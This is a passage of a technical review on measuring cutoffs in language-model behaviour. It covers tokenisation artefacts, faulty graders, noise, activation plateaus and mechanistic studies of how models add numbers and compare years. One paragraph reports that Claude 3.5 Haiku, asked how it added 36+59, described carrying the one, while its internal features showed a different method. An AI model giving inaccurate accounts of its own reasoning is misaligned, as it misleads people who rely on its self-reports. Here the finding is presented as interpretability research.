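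Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that is compatible with both views. In 80 separate runs, they randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model, then trained it further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the results fell into two groups. One had near-zero accuracy because the models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other matched or beat random guessing. The groups remained distinct when measured with a continuous loss. In related experiments on addition, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped. A sweep of one trained model covers only one training run, so a cutoff it reveals may be missing from a second model trained on the same data.

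*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

The main test in this dispute about model size also works for input sweeps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes scoring the same benchmark with both a pass/fail metric and a continuous one, and treating a jump that appears in both as evidence of a real discontinuity. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to grammar. During training, the difference in log probability between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one generally grew while accuracy rose.

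### Tokens, rare strings and wording

Even a jump in a continuous score may have little to do with the quantity in the prompt. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, varied the whole number T in the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" At each point between neighbouring values, they compared the model's outputs for the three values below with those for the three values above. Their score is 0 if the two sets of outputs are indistinguishable and 1 if an ideal classifier could always tell them apart. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the score peaked clearly around 42, as it should for a model that can order numbers. It stayed flat for the models without instruction tuning.

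When the whole prompt was just the number, all the Pythia models, a family of open models, showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The cause is probably Pythia's tokeniser, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 on as two. The Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenisers ignore how common a number is, had no peak there. Someone sweeping years could mistake the Pythia peak for a limit in what the models know about recent events.

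Tokenisation can also produce a repeating pattern in accuracy. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested addition on numbers of 1 to 100 digits and found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, leaving a shorter group at the end for other lengths. A researcher who tested only 30 and 31 digits could mistake the drop in accuracy for a cutoff at 30.

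The tokens of the answer matter as well as those of the prompt. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers, with either one token per digit or one token per number. They also trained mixed versions that used one format for input and the other for output. Models with the same output format had similar training curves, whatever their input format. At the equals sign, the models that wrote digit by digit had computed only the first digit they had to produce, while those that wrote whole numbers had computed all three. Final accuracy depended less clearly on output format, as the best checkpoints of the two mixed versions scored 98.9% and 98.6%. Still, a sweep whose answers grow from one token to two changes the task partway through. Only about 10% of the 120 papers on numerical reasoning that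 Baeumel and colleagues surveyed stated how the models split numbers.

A researcher can control for tokenisation by recording how the tokeniser splits the prompt and the expected answer at every grid point, then comparing changes in the split with the edges in the response. Counting tokens is not enough, because 1234 can become 123 and 4 or 1 and 234. *TokEval* (2026) includes a measure of how consistently a tokeniser splits numbers of the same length. If an edge coincides with a change in the split, the researcher can repeat the sweep in a format that keeps the split constant, or on a model with another tokeniser. Hanna and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding every year that GPT-2's tokeniser encodes as a single token, such as "1700", because the token "17" followed by "00" would never occur in normal text.

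Rare strings can also produce artefacts. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that typos, changed spacing and rare Unicode characters can alter both how text is split into tokens and how the model behaves. Numbers also vary in how common they are. Arnold and colleagues found a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024 in some of the Mistral and Llama models, possibly because their training data stopped around then. One control is to write the same quantity differently, for example "forty-two" instead of "42", and check whether the edge stays at the same quantity. Another is to compare the suspect value with others that are equally rare in a large text corpus.

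The wording of the prompt can also move a cutoff, so averaging over templates can make a sharp cutoff look gradual. If ten templates each have a one-step cutoff, at ten different values from 46 to 55, their average rises gradually across that range. Fitting $x_0$ and s separately for each template and then comparing them controls for this.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Across 12 templates for a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers by meaning, the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. But stable averages can hide changes on individual questions, which matter here because a sweep is used to make claims about individual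 values. Human graders checked 300 questions from six benchmarks and found that for 27% of them, a model answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others.

That result also shows why recording only the probability of "Yes" can mislead. A model may start its answer with "Legally" instead, which lowers the probability of "Yes" without changing the answer. The combined probability of "Yes" and "No" reveals this, because it falls when the model starts some other way.

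### Faulty graders

A grader, the program or model that marks the answers, can create a cutoff where the tested model's answers have none. Bie and colleagues' grader removes commas and then looks for the run of digits closest to the right sum. If the sum is 1234, it accepts "1,234" and rejects "1 234". Suppose a model adds perfectly but writes a space before the last three digits of any number from 1,000 up. This grader would give it a perfect score on sums up to 999 and zero on sums from 1,000 up.

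Scoring rules can cause errors this large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports a model that scored 0.3% when its answers had to match exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), strict matching erred in only one direction, rejecting 48 of 115 correct answers but accepting none of the 26 wrong ones. A language model judge can recognise a correct answer in other words, but it may grade the same answer differently on different runs, so its consistency needs checking.

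Some graders guess when they can't find an answer in a response. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that this fallback alone added 9.7 percentage points to one model's score on a benchmark. On another benchmark, the grader failed to find an answer in more than half of the responses but gave them no credit, so the fallback did not affect the scores. In a sweep, it is safest to count responses the grader can't read as a separate outcome and plot their rate. If that rate and accuracy both jump at the same input value, the grader is the first thing to check.

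The researcher should then read the raw answers on both sides of the edge. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes into three groups: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a correct answer, or the question or its reference answer was defective. The last group includes the age question for someone born in 2008, which has no right answer without a birthday.

### Noise and many comparisons

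If a model gets about half of its answers right, its measured accuracy on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. For 100 prompts, the number Bie and colleagues used at each length, this is 5 percentage points. The difference in accuracy between two neighbouring input values then has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point drop from one value to the next could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points takes 800 prompts per value.

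Pooling neighbouring values takes less computation. Bie and colleagues established the pattern in GPT-5's accuracy by grouping the lengths by their remainder when divided by three. Arnold and colleagues compared groups of values on each side of a possible edge, and could widen those groups. When they applied their method to successive stages of a model's training, some peaks came from a single stage, after which the output returned almost to what it had been. They confirmed this by comparing the stages just before and just after. Wider groups averaged such outliers away. In a prompt sweep, though, an isolated change might be a real failure, as in the invented example of a lapse on 29 February, so rerunning that value with new prompts is better than smoothing it away.

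Testing many pairs of neighbouring values produces false edges by chance. A grid of 100 values has 99 such pairs. If nothing changes anywhere and the researcher tests each pair at the usual 5% level, about five will look like edges. A grid of 100 by 100 operands has 19,800 neighbouring pairs and would produce about 990 false edges. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of about 0.05% for 99 pairs. Alternatively, the researcher can treat the first sweep as a search and test each candidate again on fresh prompts. A second test at the 5% level would leave an average of about 0.25 false edges on the small grid and 50 on the large one, so the large grid also needs a stricter test.

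### Activation plateaus

Experiments on activation plateaus avoid most of these problems, because they vary the model's internal vectors instead of the text. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts, A and B, and recorded the vector at the last token after the model's first layer. They then ran prompt A again but replaced that vector with a mixture of the two:

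$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

where A and B now stand for the recorded vectors. They increased α from 0 to 1 over 50 evenly spaced values and measured how far the model's final internal vector moved from its original position. This distance is continuous, and they took it before the softmax, so neither a pass mark nor the softmax can be responsible for a jump. Nor does the tokenisation change along the way, and there are no answers to grade.

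One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output started on a plateau, where it hardly changed, then shifted suddenly to a second plateau. For a pair with similar meanings, in which a cloud of "mist" became a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In models with random weights, the typical curve was close to a straight line. It became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. This is good evidence that training produces the sharp changes, since the untrained models had the same architecture. The results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

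*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures the width of a plateau by counting the steps from a starting vector until the output has moved by more than a fixed distance. This works for comparing plateaus, but it can't show that a change is sudden, because an output that changes steadily would also pass that distance at some step. Janiak and colleagues used the maximum slope of the whole curve, which can show that a change is sudden.

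The mixed vectors correspond to no actual text, and the prompts in these experiments differed by a word rather than a number. A plateau between "very" and "in" therefore doesn't establish that a model has a plateau on each side of a numerical boundary. If a sweep over birth dates finds a cutoff between 15 and 16 June, a researcher could test for this by mixing the vectors for those two dates, and then those for 10 and 11 June, where the answer stays the same. A sudden shift for only the first pair would suggest that the model has learned a sharp boundary there.

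## Where learned addition rules stop working

A sweep over sums can cover every pair of numbers in a range and record what happens inside the model for each pair. An operand plot shows the results, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The shade of each cell shows how active one neuron or feature is on that sum.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, made such plots for neurons in four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. Their prompts looked like "226-68=", with both numbers between 0 and 300, and covered all four basic arithmetic operations. To find the neurons that mattered, they replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from an unrelated prompt and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers.

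Many of these neurons had simple patterns on the plots. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of those numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics and sort most of them into four types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
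| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Pattern | The digits match a template | The result has 5 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Any number minus itself, which promotes the answer 0 |

Some division neurons also promote two to four unrelated answers. None of the arithmetic neurons works out a whole sum. Those that respond to only one number often pass that information to later layers. The others raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern, and the right answer usually has the highest logit because it fits many patterns at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the matching prompts fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Accuracy did not drop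 to zero because the remaining heuristics still supported the right answer.

The classification covered 91% of the important neurons, but the labels are loose. A neuron gets a label if at least 60% of the k prompts that the heuristic should cover are among the k prompts on which the neuron contributes most. On this grid, 4,216 subtractions have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron needs only 2,530 of them among its top 4,216 to count as a detector for that range, so it could miss two-fifths of them and keep the label. Such gaps are visible in the operand plot but not in the label.

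Gaps and weak responses also seem to explain the model's errors better than missing heuristics do. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer. Llama3-8B got 97% of the 90,601 additions on this grid right, but that percentage doesn't show whether the roughly 2,700 errors are scattered or fill one region. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, got only 30% and 23% right.

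### Two paths to 36+59

Lindsey and colleagues made operand plots for features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation on the "=" token against a and b. Stripes parallel to an axis mean the feature depends on only one of the numbers. Diagonal stripes mean it depends on the sum, and a regular grid of dots means it depends on the final digits of both numbers. The table shows what perfectly clean features would look like.

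| What the feature detects | Pattern on the plot | Active cells out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The first number ends in 6 | Ten parallel stripes | 1,000 |
| The first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | A grid of separate dots | 100 |
| The sum is between 88 and 97 | One diagonal band | 935 |
| The sum ends in 5 | Twenty thin diagonals | 1,000 |
| The sum is 95 | One thin diagonal | 96 |

For 36+59, the attribution graph shows two paths that run in parallel.

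1. Some features register the final digits, 6 and 9, and others register the approximate size of each number.
2. On the ones-digit path, a "lookup table" feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. It activates features for "the sum ends in 5".
3. On the magnitude path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for "the sum is about 92".
4. Both paths raise the logits of the answers they favour. Of the numbers close to 92, only 95 ends in 5, so 95 gets the most support.

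The operand plots show why two imprecise paths can give an exact answer. If the magnitude path favours sums from 88 to 97, its diagonal band overlaps the twenty thin diagonals for sums ending in 5 only along the line a + b = 95.

No step in this account carries a one. The magnitude path only has to distinguish 95 from 85 and 105, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, its explanation described the method taught in school, including carrying the one. But the graph for its answer of 95 contained the same lookup and magnitude features as before. A model's description of its own method is therefore not a reliable guide to where that method might fail.

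The Anthropic team tested the two paths by reversing the activations of selected features. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the magnitude path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths, but not every detail of the account.

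### The parallelogram constraint

It might seem simpler for a model to have one feature for "the sum is 5" that reads both numbers directly. The way a feature computes its activation rules this out. A feature adds up weighted inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. If the two numbers contribute separately, the total before the threshold has the form

$$f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y) + c$$

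where g(x) is the contribution of the first number, h(y) that of the second, and c is a constant. Now compare four sums:

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

The parallelogram constraint applies to a feature that is active on a + b when s(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c exceeds a threshold. For such a feature, s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4), because both sides equal g(1) + g(2) + h(3) + h(4) + 2c. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. The feature must therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

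On an operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a rectangle. A feature that is active at two opposite corners must also be active at one of the others. A thin diagonal line breaks this requirement, so it can't arise in one step. Stripes parallel to an axis meet the requirement, and so does the grid of dots for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". A feature can also detect in one step whether a sum is at least 10, because that region has only one edge. A model needs an intermediate step to detect a particular sum or a narrow range of sums, and the lookup features provide that step. For example, the features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6+9 and for 7+8.

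The constraint also suggests how a defect would appear in a sweep. If the lookup feature for 6+9 were missing and nothing compensated for it, the errors would fall on 100 evenly spaced dots. A sweep that tried only multiples of ten would miss them all, while a sweep over every b with a fixed at 36 would find all ten in its row.

### Addition outside the grid

An operand plot shows a feature's activation on all 10,000 prompts, so it describes the feature completely within that set. It does not show how the feature behaves on numbers above 99 or in other kinds of text.

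Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6+9 was also active in text with no plus sign, in a table of rising costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped produce the final 5. When the team replaced it with a feature for 9+9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

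A feature's effect can also change with context. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4+5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also activated features that use 9 as an intermediate result, and the model correctly answered 27. An operand plot of simple sums shows when such a feature is active, but it would not reveal its role in intermediate steps.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, use the same neurons for a calculation when it is written in different forms. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and identified the important neurons separately for each form. The three sets overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per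 late layer and neutralising the other neurons in those layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance.

The shared neurons only partly keep the same role. In the 8-billion-weight model, 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had the same heuristic types in all three forms, compared with an average of 30.6% over the four operations. Partial agreement was much more common. For addition, a neuron's sets of types in two forms overlapped by 0.83 on average, where 1 means identical.

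Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in the same circuit rather than different circuits. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest, because both runs used the same numbers and some of the copied activations came from layers where a simple classifier could already read off the answer. Copying them may just have transferred the finished answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons can deliver an answer in either form, but it doesn't show what went wrong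 in the failed run.

The three forms have different limits even if they share neurons. The 8-billion-weight model solved 75% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as symbols, 97% when written as code and 65% when written as word problems. The smallest model solved 21%, 73% and 48%, respectively.

### Long numbers and close carries

Two-digit sums are easy for large models, so Bie and colleagues varied the number of digits instead. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for all six models that had to answer without running code: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. But models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

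Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the failures. A close-carry error happens when a column adds to 9 and the model carries a one, or when a column adds to 10 and the model fails to carry. For example, an answer to 10+19 that starts with 3 is a close-carry error, because the ones column adds to 9. A misalignment error happens when the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways by a few digits. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

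| Model | Share of mistakes that were close-carry or misalignment errors |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors, in which the model shifts a number by one or more places. The size of the shift often matched the way a model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to split numbers into groups of three digits, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted it by one.

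For close-carry errors, the length of the numbers matters mainly because longer numbers contain more close columns. Bie and colleagues propose that a model fails at each close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close. If p is 2%, this gives the following accuracy.

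| Digits in each number | Close carries, on average | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 92% |
| 50 | 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 20 | 67% |

In this example, every error happens at a column that adds up to 9 or 10. A sweep over length shows only a smooth decline in accuracy, so length is the wrong parameter for finding the rule's limit.

To test the proposal, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries a model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, so the errors are not fully independent of position.

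All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not establish how accurately the strongest models of late 2026 add long numbers. The results also apply only to answers given without tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from sums where it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

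### How far a sum is from the next carry

The distinction between close columns and others is coarse, because a column that adds up to 9 may be just short of a carry or almost a tenth away. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, used a finer measure. A person adds from right to left and knows each carry before using it. A language model that writes from left to right has to estimate the carry from columns whose answers it has not yet written. The "carry potential" measures how much those columns contribute:

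$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum for the column after that, and so on. The actual carry is the carry potential Φ rounded down. In 123+392+136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The carry potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1.

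This measure is consistent with the results for long numbers. In a sum of two numbers, a column total of 9, including any carry it receives, means that Φ is between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 means that Φ is between 1 and 1.1. The close carries are therefore the cases where Φ is within about 0.1 of the boundary at 1.

Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They ended each answer at the first wrong digit, so that one error could not cause others. Errors of exactly one were most frequent when Φ was close to a whole number and least frequent about halfway between whole numbers. To explain this pattern, they propose that the model estimates Φ with a normally distributed error and rounds the estimate down. The chance of a wrong carry is then

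$$P(\text{error}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the error, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The best fit for three numbers was σ = 0.05, and the curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. For four numbers σ rose to 0.12, and for five to 0.25. These values imply the following error rates.

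| Numbers added | Error rate at Φ = 1.02 | Error rate at Φ = 1.10 | Error rate at Φ = 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 34% | 2% | Below 0.01% |
| Four | 43% | 20% | Below 0.01% |
| Five | 47% | 34% | 5% |

With three numbers, errors stay within a narrow strip around each boundary. With five, the strips are so wide that they meet. In this account, the error depends on the sum and doesn't change between runs, because Wen and colleagues used greedy decoding. A prompt that fails once should therefore fail every time, which makes failures easy to confirm once a sweep has found them.

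They also changed the model's final internal vector, moving it along the line between two neighbouring carry states. In two sums where the model had narrowly chosen the wrong digit, pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3 were enough to correct it. In two sums far from a boundary, changing the answer took a push of about 0.5. We would expect this pattern if the model's internal estimate of the carry were gradual, although the comparison includes only four examples.

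Another experiment suggests that the model's weak point is estimating the carry, not adding the digits within a column. Wen and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal vector. Combining the probes' column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true column sum and the probes' carry.

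### Carries that pass through many columns

Some carries depend on digits many columns away. For example, 3456+6543 is 9999, but 3456+6544 is 10000. Raising the last digit of the second number by one changes every digit of the answer, because the other three columns each add up to 9 and pass on any carry they receive. The length of such a carry chain is the number of consecutive columns that add up to 9.

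In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) varied the chain length while keeping both numbers at 32 digits, so prompt length could not affect the result. They studied masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. The usual procedure fills in the digit with the highest predicted probability first. They compared this with filling in digits from right to left, the direction in which carries travel.

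The main models had only 0.35 million weights and learned from 20,000 sums. One received standard training, and two others used recent methods that adapt training to the order in which digits are usually filled in. PUMA trains on partly filled answers in which the digits the model was most confident about were filled in first, and PAPL gives extra weight to digits that the model already predicts well. The table shows the share of answers each model got completely right when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about.

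| Minimum chain length | Standard training | PUMA | PAPL, milder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sums | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 86.4% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| 24 | 99.4% | 86.8% | 25.4% |
| 28 | 99.2% | 90.8% | 2.6% |

The PAPL model was almost perfect on 10,000 ordinary sums but failed nearly every sum with a chain of 28 or more consecutive columns that each add up to 9. Random testing misses this failure because long chains are rare. A column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so 10,000 random sums of 32-digit numbers contain only about 26 chains of four or more columns. The chance that they contain a chain of eight or more is about 0.2%.

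The sweep shows no cutoff, though. The PAPL model's accuracy declined over the whole range, and the PUMA model did no worse on the longest chains than on those of four or more. With 500 sums at each setting, the small differences in the first column come from only a few wrong answers and could easily be chance.

The standard-training model and the PUMA model had perfect accuracy at every chain length when they filled in the digits from right to left. These two models could therefore handle long chains, and their errors came from the order in which they filled in the digits. The PAPL model still got only 3.0% of the longest chains right, so changing the order did not help it much.

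For PUMA, Kim and No could state the faulty rule exactly. The vulnerable digit is in the column just above the chain, because it depends on the carry coming out of the chain. In 751 cases, the model filled in this digit before any digit of the chain. Each time, the digit matched a rule that uses only that column's own digits and assumes an incoming carry of 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The digit was correct in the 441 cases where that assumption was right and wrong in the other 310.

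LLaDA-8B, a much larger diffusion model, had a milder version of the problem. On 200 sums with a chain of 28, it got 8.5% wrong when it first filled in the digits it was most confident about, and none wrong when it worked from right to left. Most language models can only write an answer from left to right, so these error rates do not apply directly to them.

### From two digits to three

A model may also fail on larger numbers because the prompt looks different, and a sweep that changes size and format together can't separate the two causes. Shintani (2026) separated them in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, using models small enough to control completely. The first experiments trained a single-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form "49+07=056".

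That training set contains all 200 steps of schoolbook addition, which are the 100 pairs of digits, each with and without an incoming carry. A model that had learned the general method could apply the same steps to longer numbers. A random held-out set would not test whether a model had learned that method, as Shintani showed with a simple program that only stored the steps seen in training. The program scored 100% on a random fifth of the sums and 0% on a test that withheld sustained carry chains from training.

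Shintani tested the transformer by changing one thing at a time, first adding a leading zero to each number in the same sums, then using real three-digit numbers. A second version of the model was also trained on the sums with extra zeros.

| Test | Example | Trained on the two-digit format only | Trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar format | 49+07=056 | 92.0% | 58.9% |
| Same values, extra zeros | 049+007=0056 | 0.08% | 44.3% |
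| Three-digit values, no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 | 0.02% | 0.00% |

The extra zeros alone ruined the first model's accuracy. Someone testing only three-digit numbers might have blamed the larger values or the carries. Training on both formats reduced the layout problem, but the model still got every three-digit sum wrong.

The next obstacle was the hundreds digit, which in the training sums is always 0 or 1, and is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. Two rules therefore fit all 10,000 training sums: "write the hundreds digit of the sum" and "write 1 if there is a carry from the tens, otherwise 0". For 241+320, the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. A version of the model with a different encoding of digit positions strongly favoured the digit that the carry rule predicts. Shintani then added training examples aimed at this confusion, which reversed the preference.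 Adding the same amount of ordinary data did not reverse it.

Even so, the model got only 2.5% to 4.5% of the three-digit sums completely right. It now often wrote the correct upper digits but the wrong lower ones. Shintani added examples to a model with the carry problem repaired, teaching the lower digits together with the correct upper digits. Accuracy rose to 54% to 70%, depending on the type of carry, compared with 31% to 42% after the same amount of control data.

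When a two-layer model still got a sum wrong but had the upper digits right, usually only the tens digit was wrong. That digit tended to be too low when there was no carry into the hundreds and too high when there was one. A further set of examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on sums that carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%, averaged over ten training runs.

These models are far smaller than any commercial system, so their error rates don't indicate how well a commercial system adds. But they do show that a single drop in accuracy can hide several limits. A sweep from two-digit to three-digit numbers on the original model would show accuracy falling to almost zero at 100. Shintani could measure the problems with the hundreds digit, the lower digits and the tens digit only after repairing the ones before them.

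## Cutoffs in years, dates and line widths

Predicting a later year is easier than adding because many answers are correct. A sweep can still test for a precise cutoff, since the lowest valid answer rises by one each time the start year does.

Hanna and colleagues ran such a sweep on GPT-2 Small in 2023. Their main template was "The war lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17", where YY is the last two digits of the start year. They used every value of YY from 02 to 98, replaced "war" with nouns from a list of 120, such as "siege" and "dynasty", and included earlier centuries. They drew 10,000 prompts at random, about 100 for each value of YY, and averaged the model's probabilities for each value.

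The probability difference (valid endings minus invalid ones) averaged 81.7%, which means about 91% of the probability was on valid endings if nearly all of it fell on two-digit years. Cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0%. The most probable ending was valid on every prompt, and the averaged probabilities changed abruptly at the start year.

In the same sweep, the probabilities drop again about 15 to 20 years after the start year, a boundary that the rule "predict a later year" leaves out. For a war that began in 1711, GPT-2 gives a higher probability to an end in the 1710s or 1720s than to one in the 1780s, although both are valid. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last. Separate curves for short events such as "siege" and long ones such as "dynasty" would test that explanation. The probability difference can't show this upper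 boundary because it treats all later years alike.

### Neurons that compute greater-than only in sum

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit of components responsible. They fed one component an altered prompt with the start year 01, while the rest of the model received the original. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 41 then raises the probability of years after 01, so the model gives more probability to invalid years.

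1. Seven attention heads in the middle and later layers read the start year and copy it to the last position.
2. The MLPs in the last four of the model's twelve layers use the copied year. The earliest of these four mostly passes information to the others.
3. The next two raise the logits of years after the start year.
4. The last one mainly raises roughly the first 50 years after it.

When only this circuit received the real start year and everything else received 01, the probability difference was still 72.7%, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than in the full model. With the inputs reversed, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

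No single neuron in these MLPs computes greater-than. If x is the start year and y a possible end year, neuron i adds

$$a_i(x)\,w_i(y)$$

to the logit of y. Here $a_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_i(y)$ is its fixed effect on each end year. The activation can only scale that fixed pattern. If the pattern jumps between 40 and 41, the jump stays there for every start year and merely becomes larger or smaller. A greater-than rule needs a jump that moves with x.

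The sum over many neurons doesn't have this restriction. Hanna and colleagues examined one MLP with 3,072 neurons, most of which hardly mattered. Of the others, one always favoured later years, another had almost no effect for start years from about 10 to 50, and a third lowered the logits of all end years when the start year was in the last decade of the century. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than. With the top 100 or 200, the logits rose consistently from each start year to the next year.

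### The same circuit on other prompts

A sweep over start years says nothing about other wordings, so Hanna and colleagues also tried different templates.

| Prompt | GPT-2's prediction | Components used |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Later years (right) | Almost the same circuit |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Later years (right) | The circuit plus one MLP and two heads |
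| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Later years (wrong) | The same circuit |
| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Later numbers (wrong) | The same circuit |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY itself (wrong) | Other components |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Years on both sides of YY (partly wrong) | Other components |

The circuit is active on the "ended ... started" and BC prompts even though the answer should be a smaller number, and disrupting it there improves the predictions. GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit on "17YY is smaller than 17", although it would give a valid answer there.

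These failures depend on the wording, so the original sweep would not have exposed them even if it had covered every year in every century. A sweep of the "ended ... started" template would also have shown a boundary at the start year, but with the probability on the wrong side. A clear boundary is therefore evidence that the model compares years, but not that it makes the comparison the sentence calls for.

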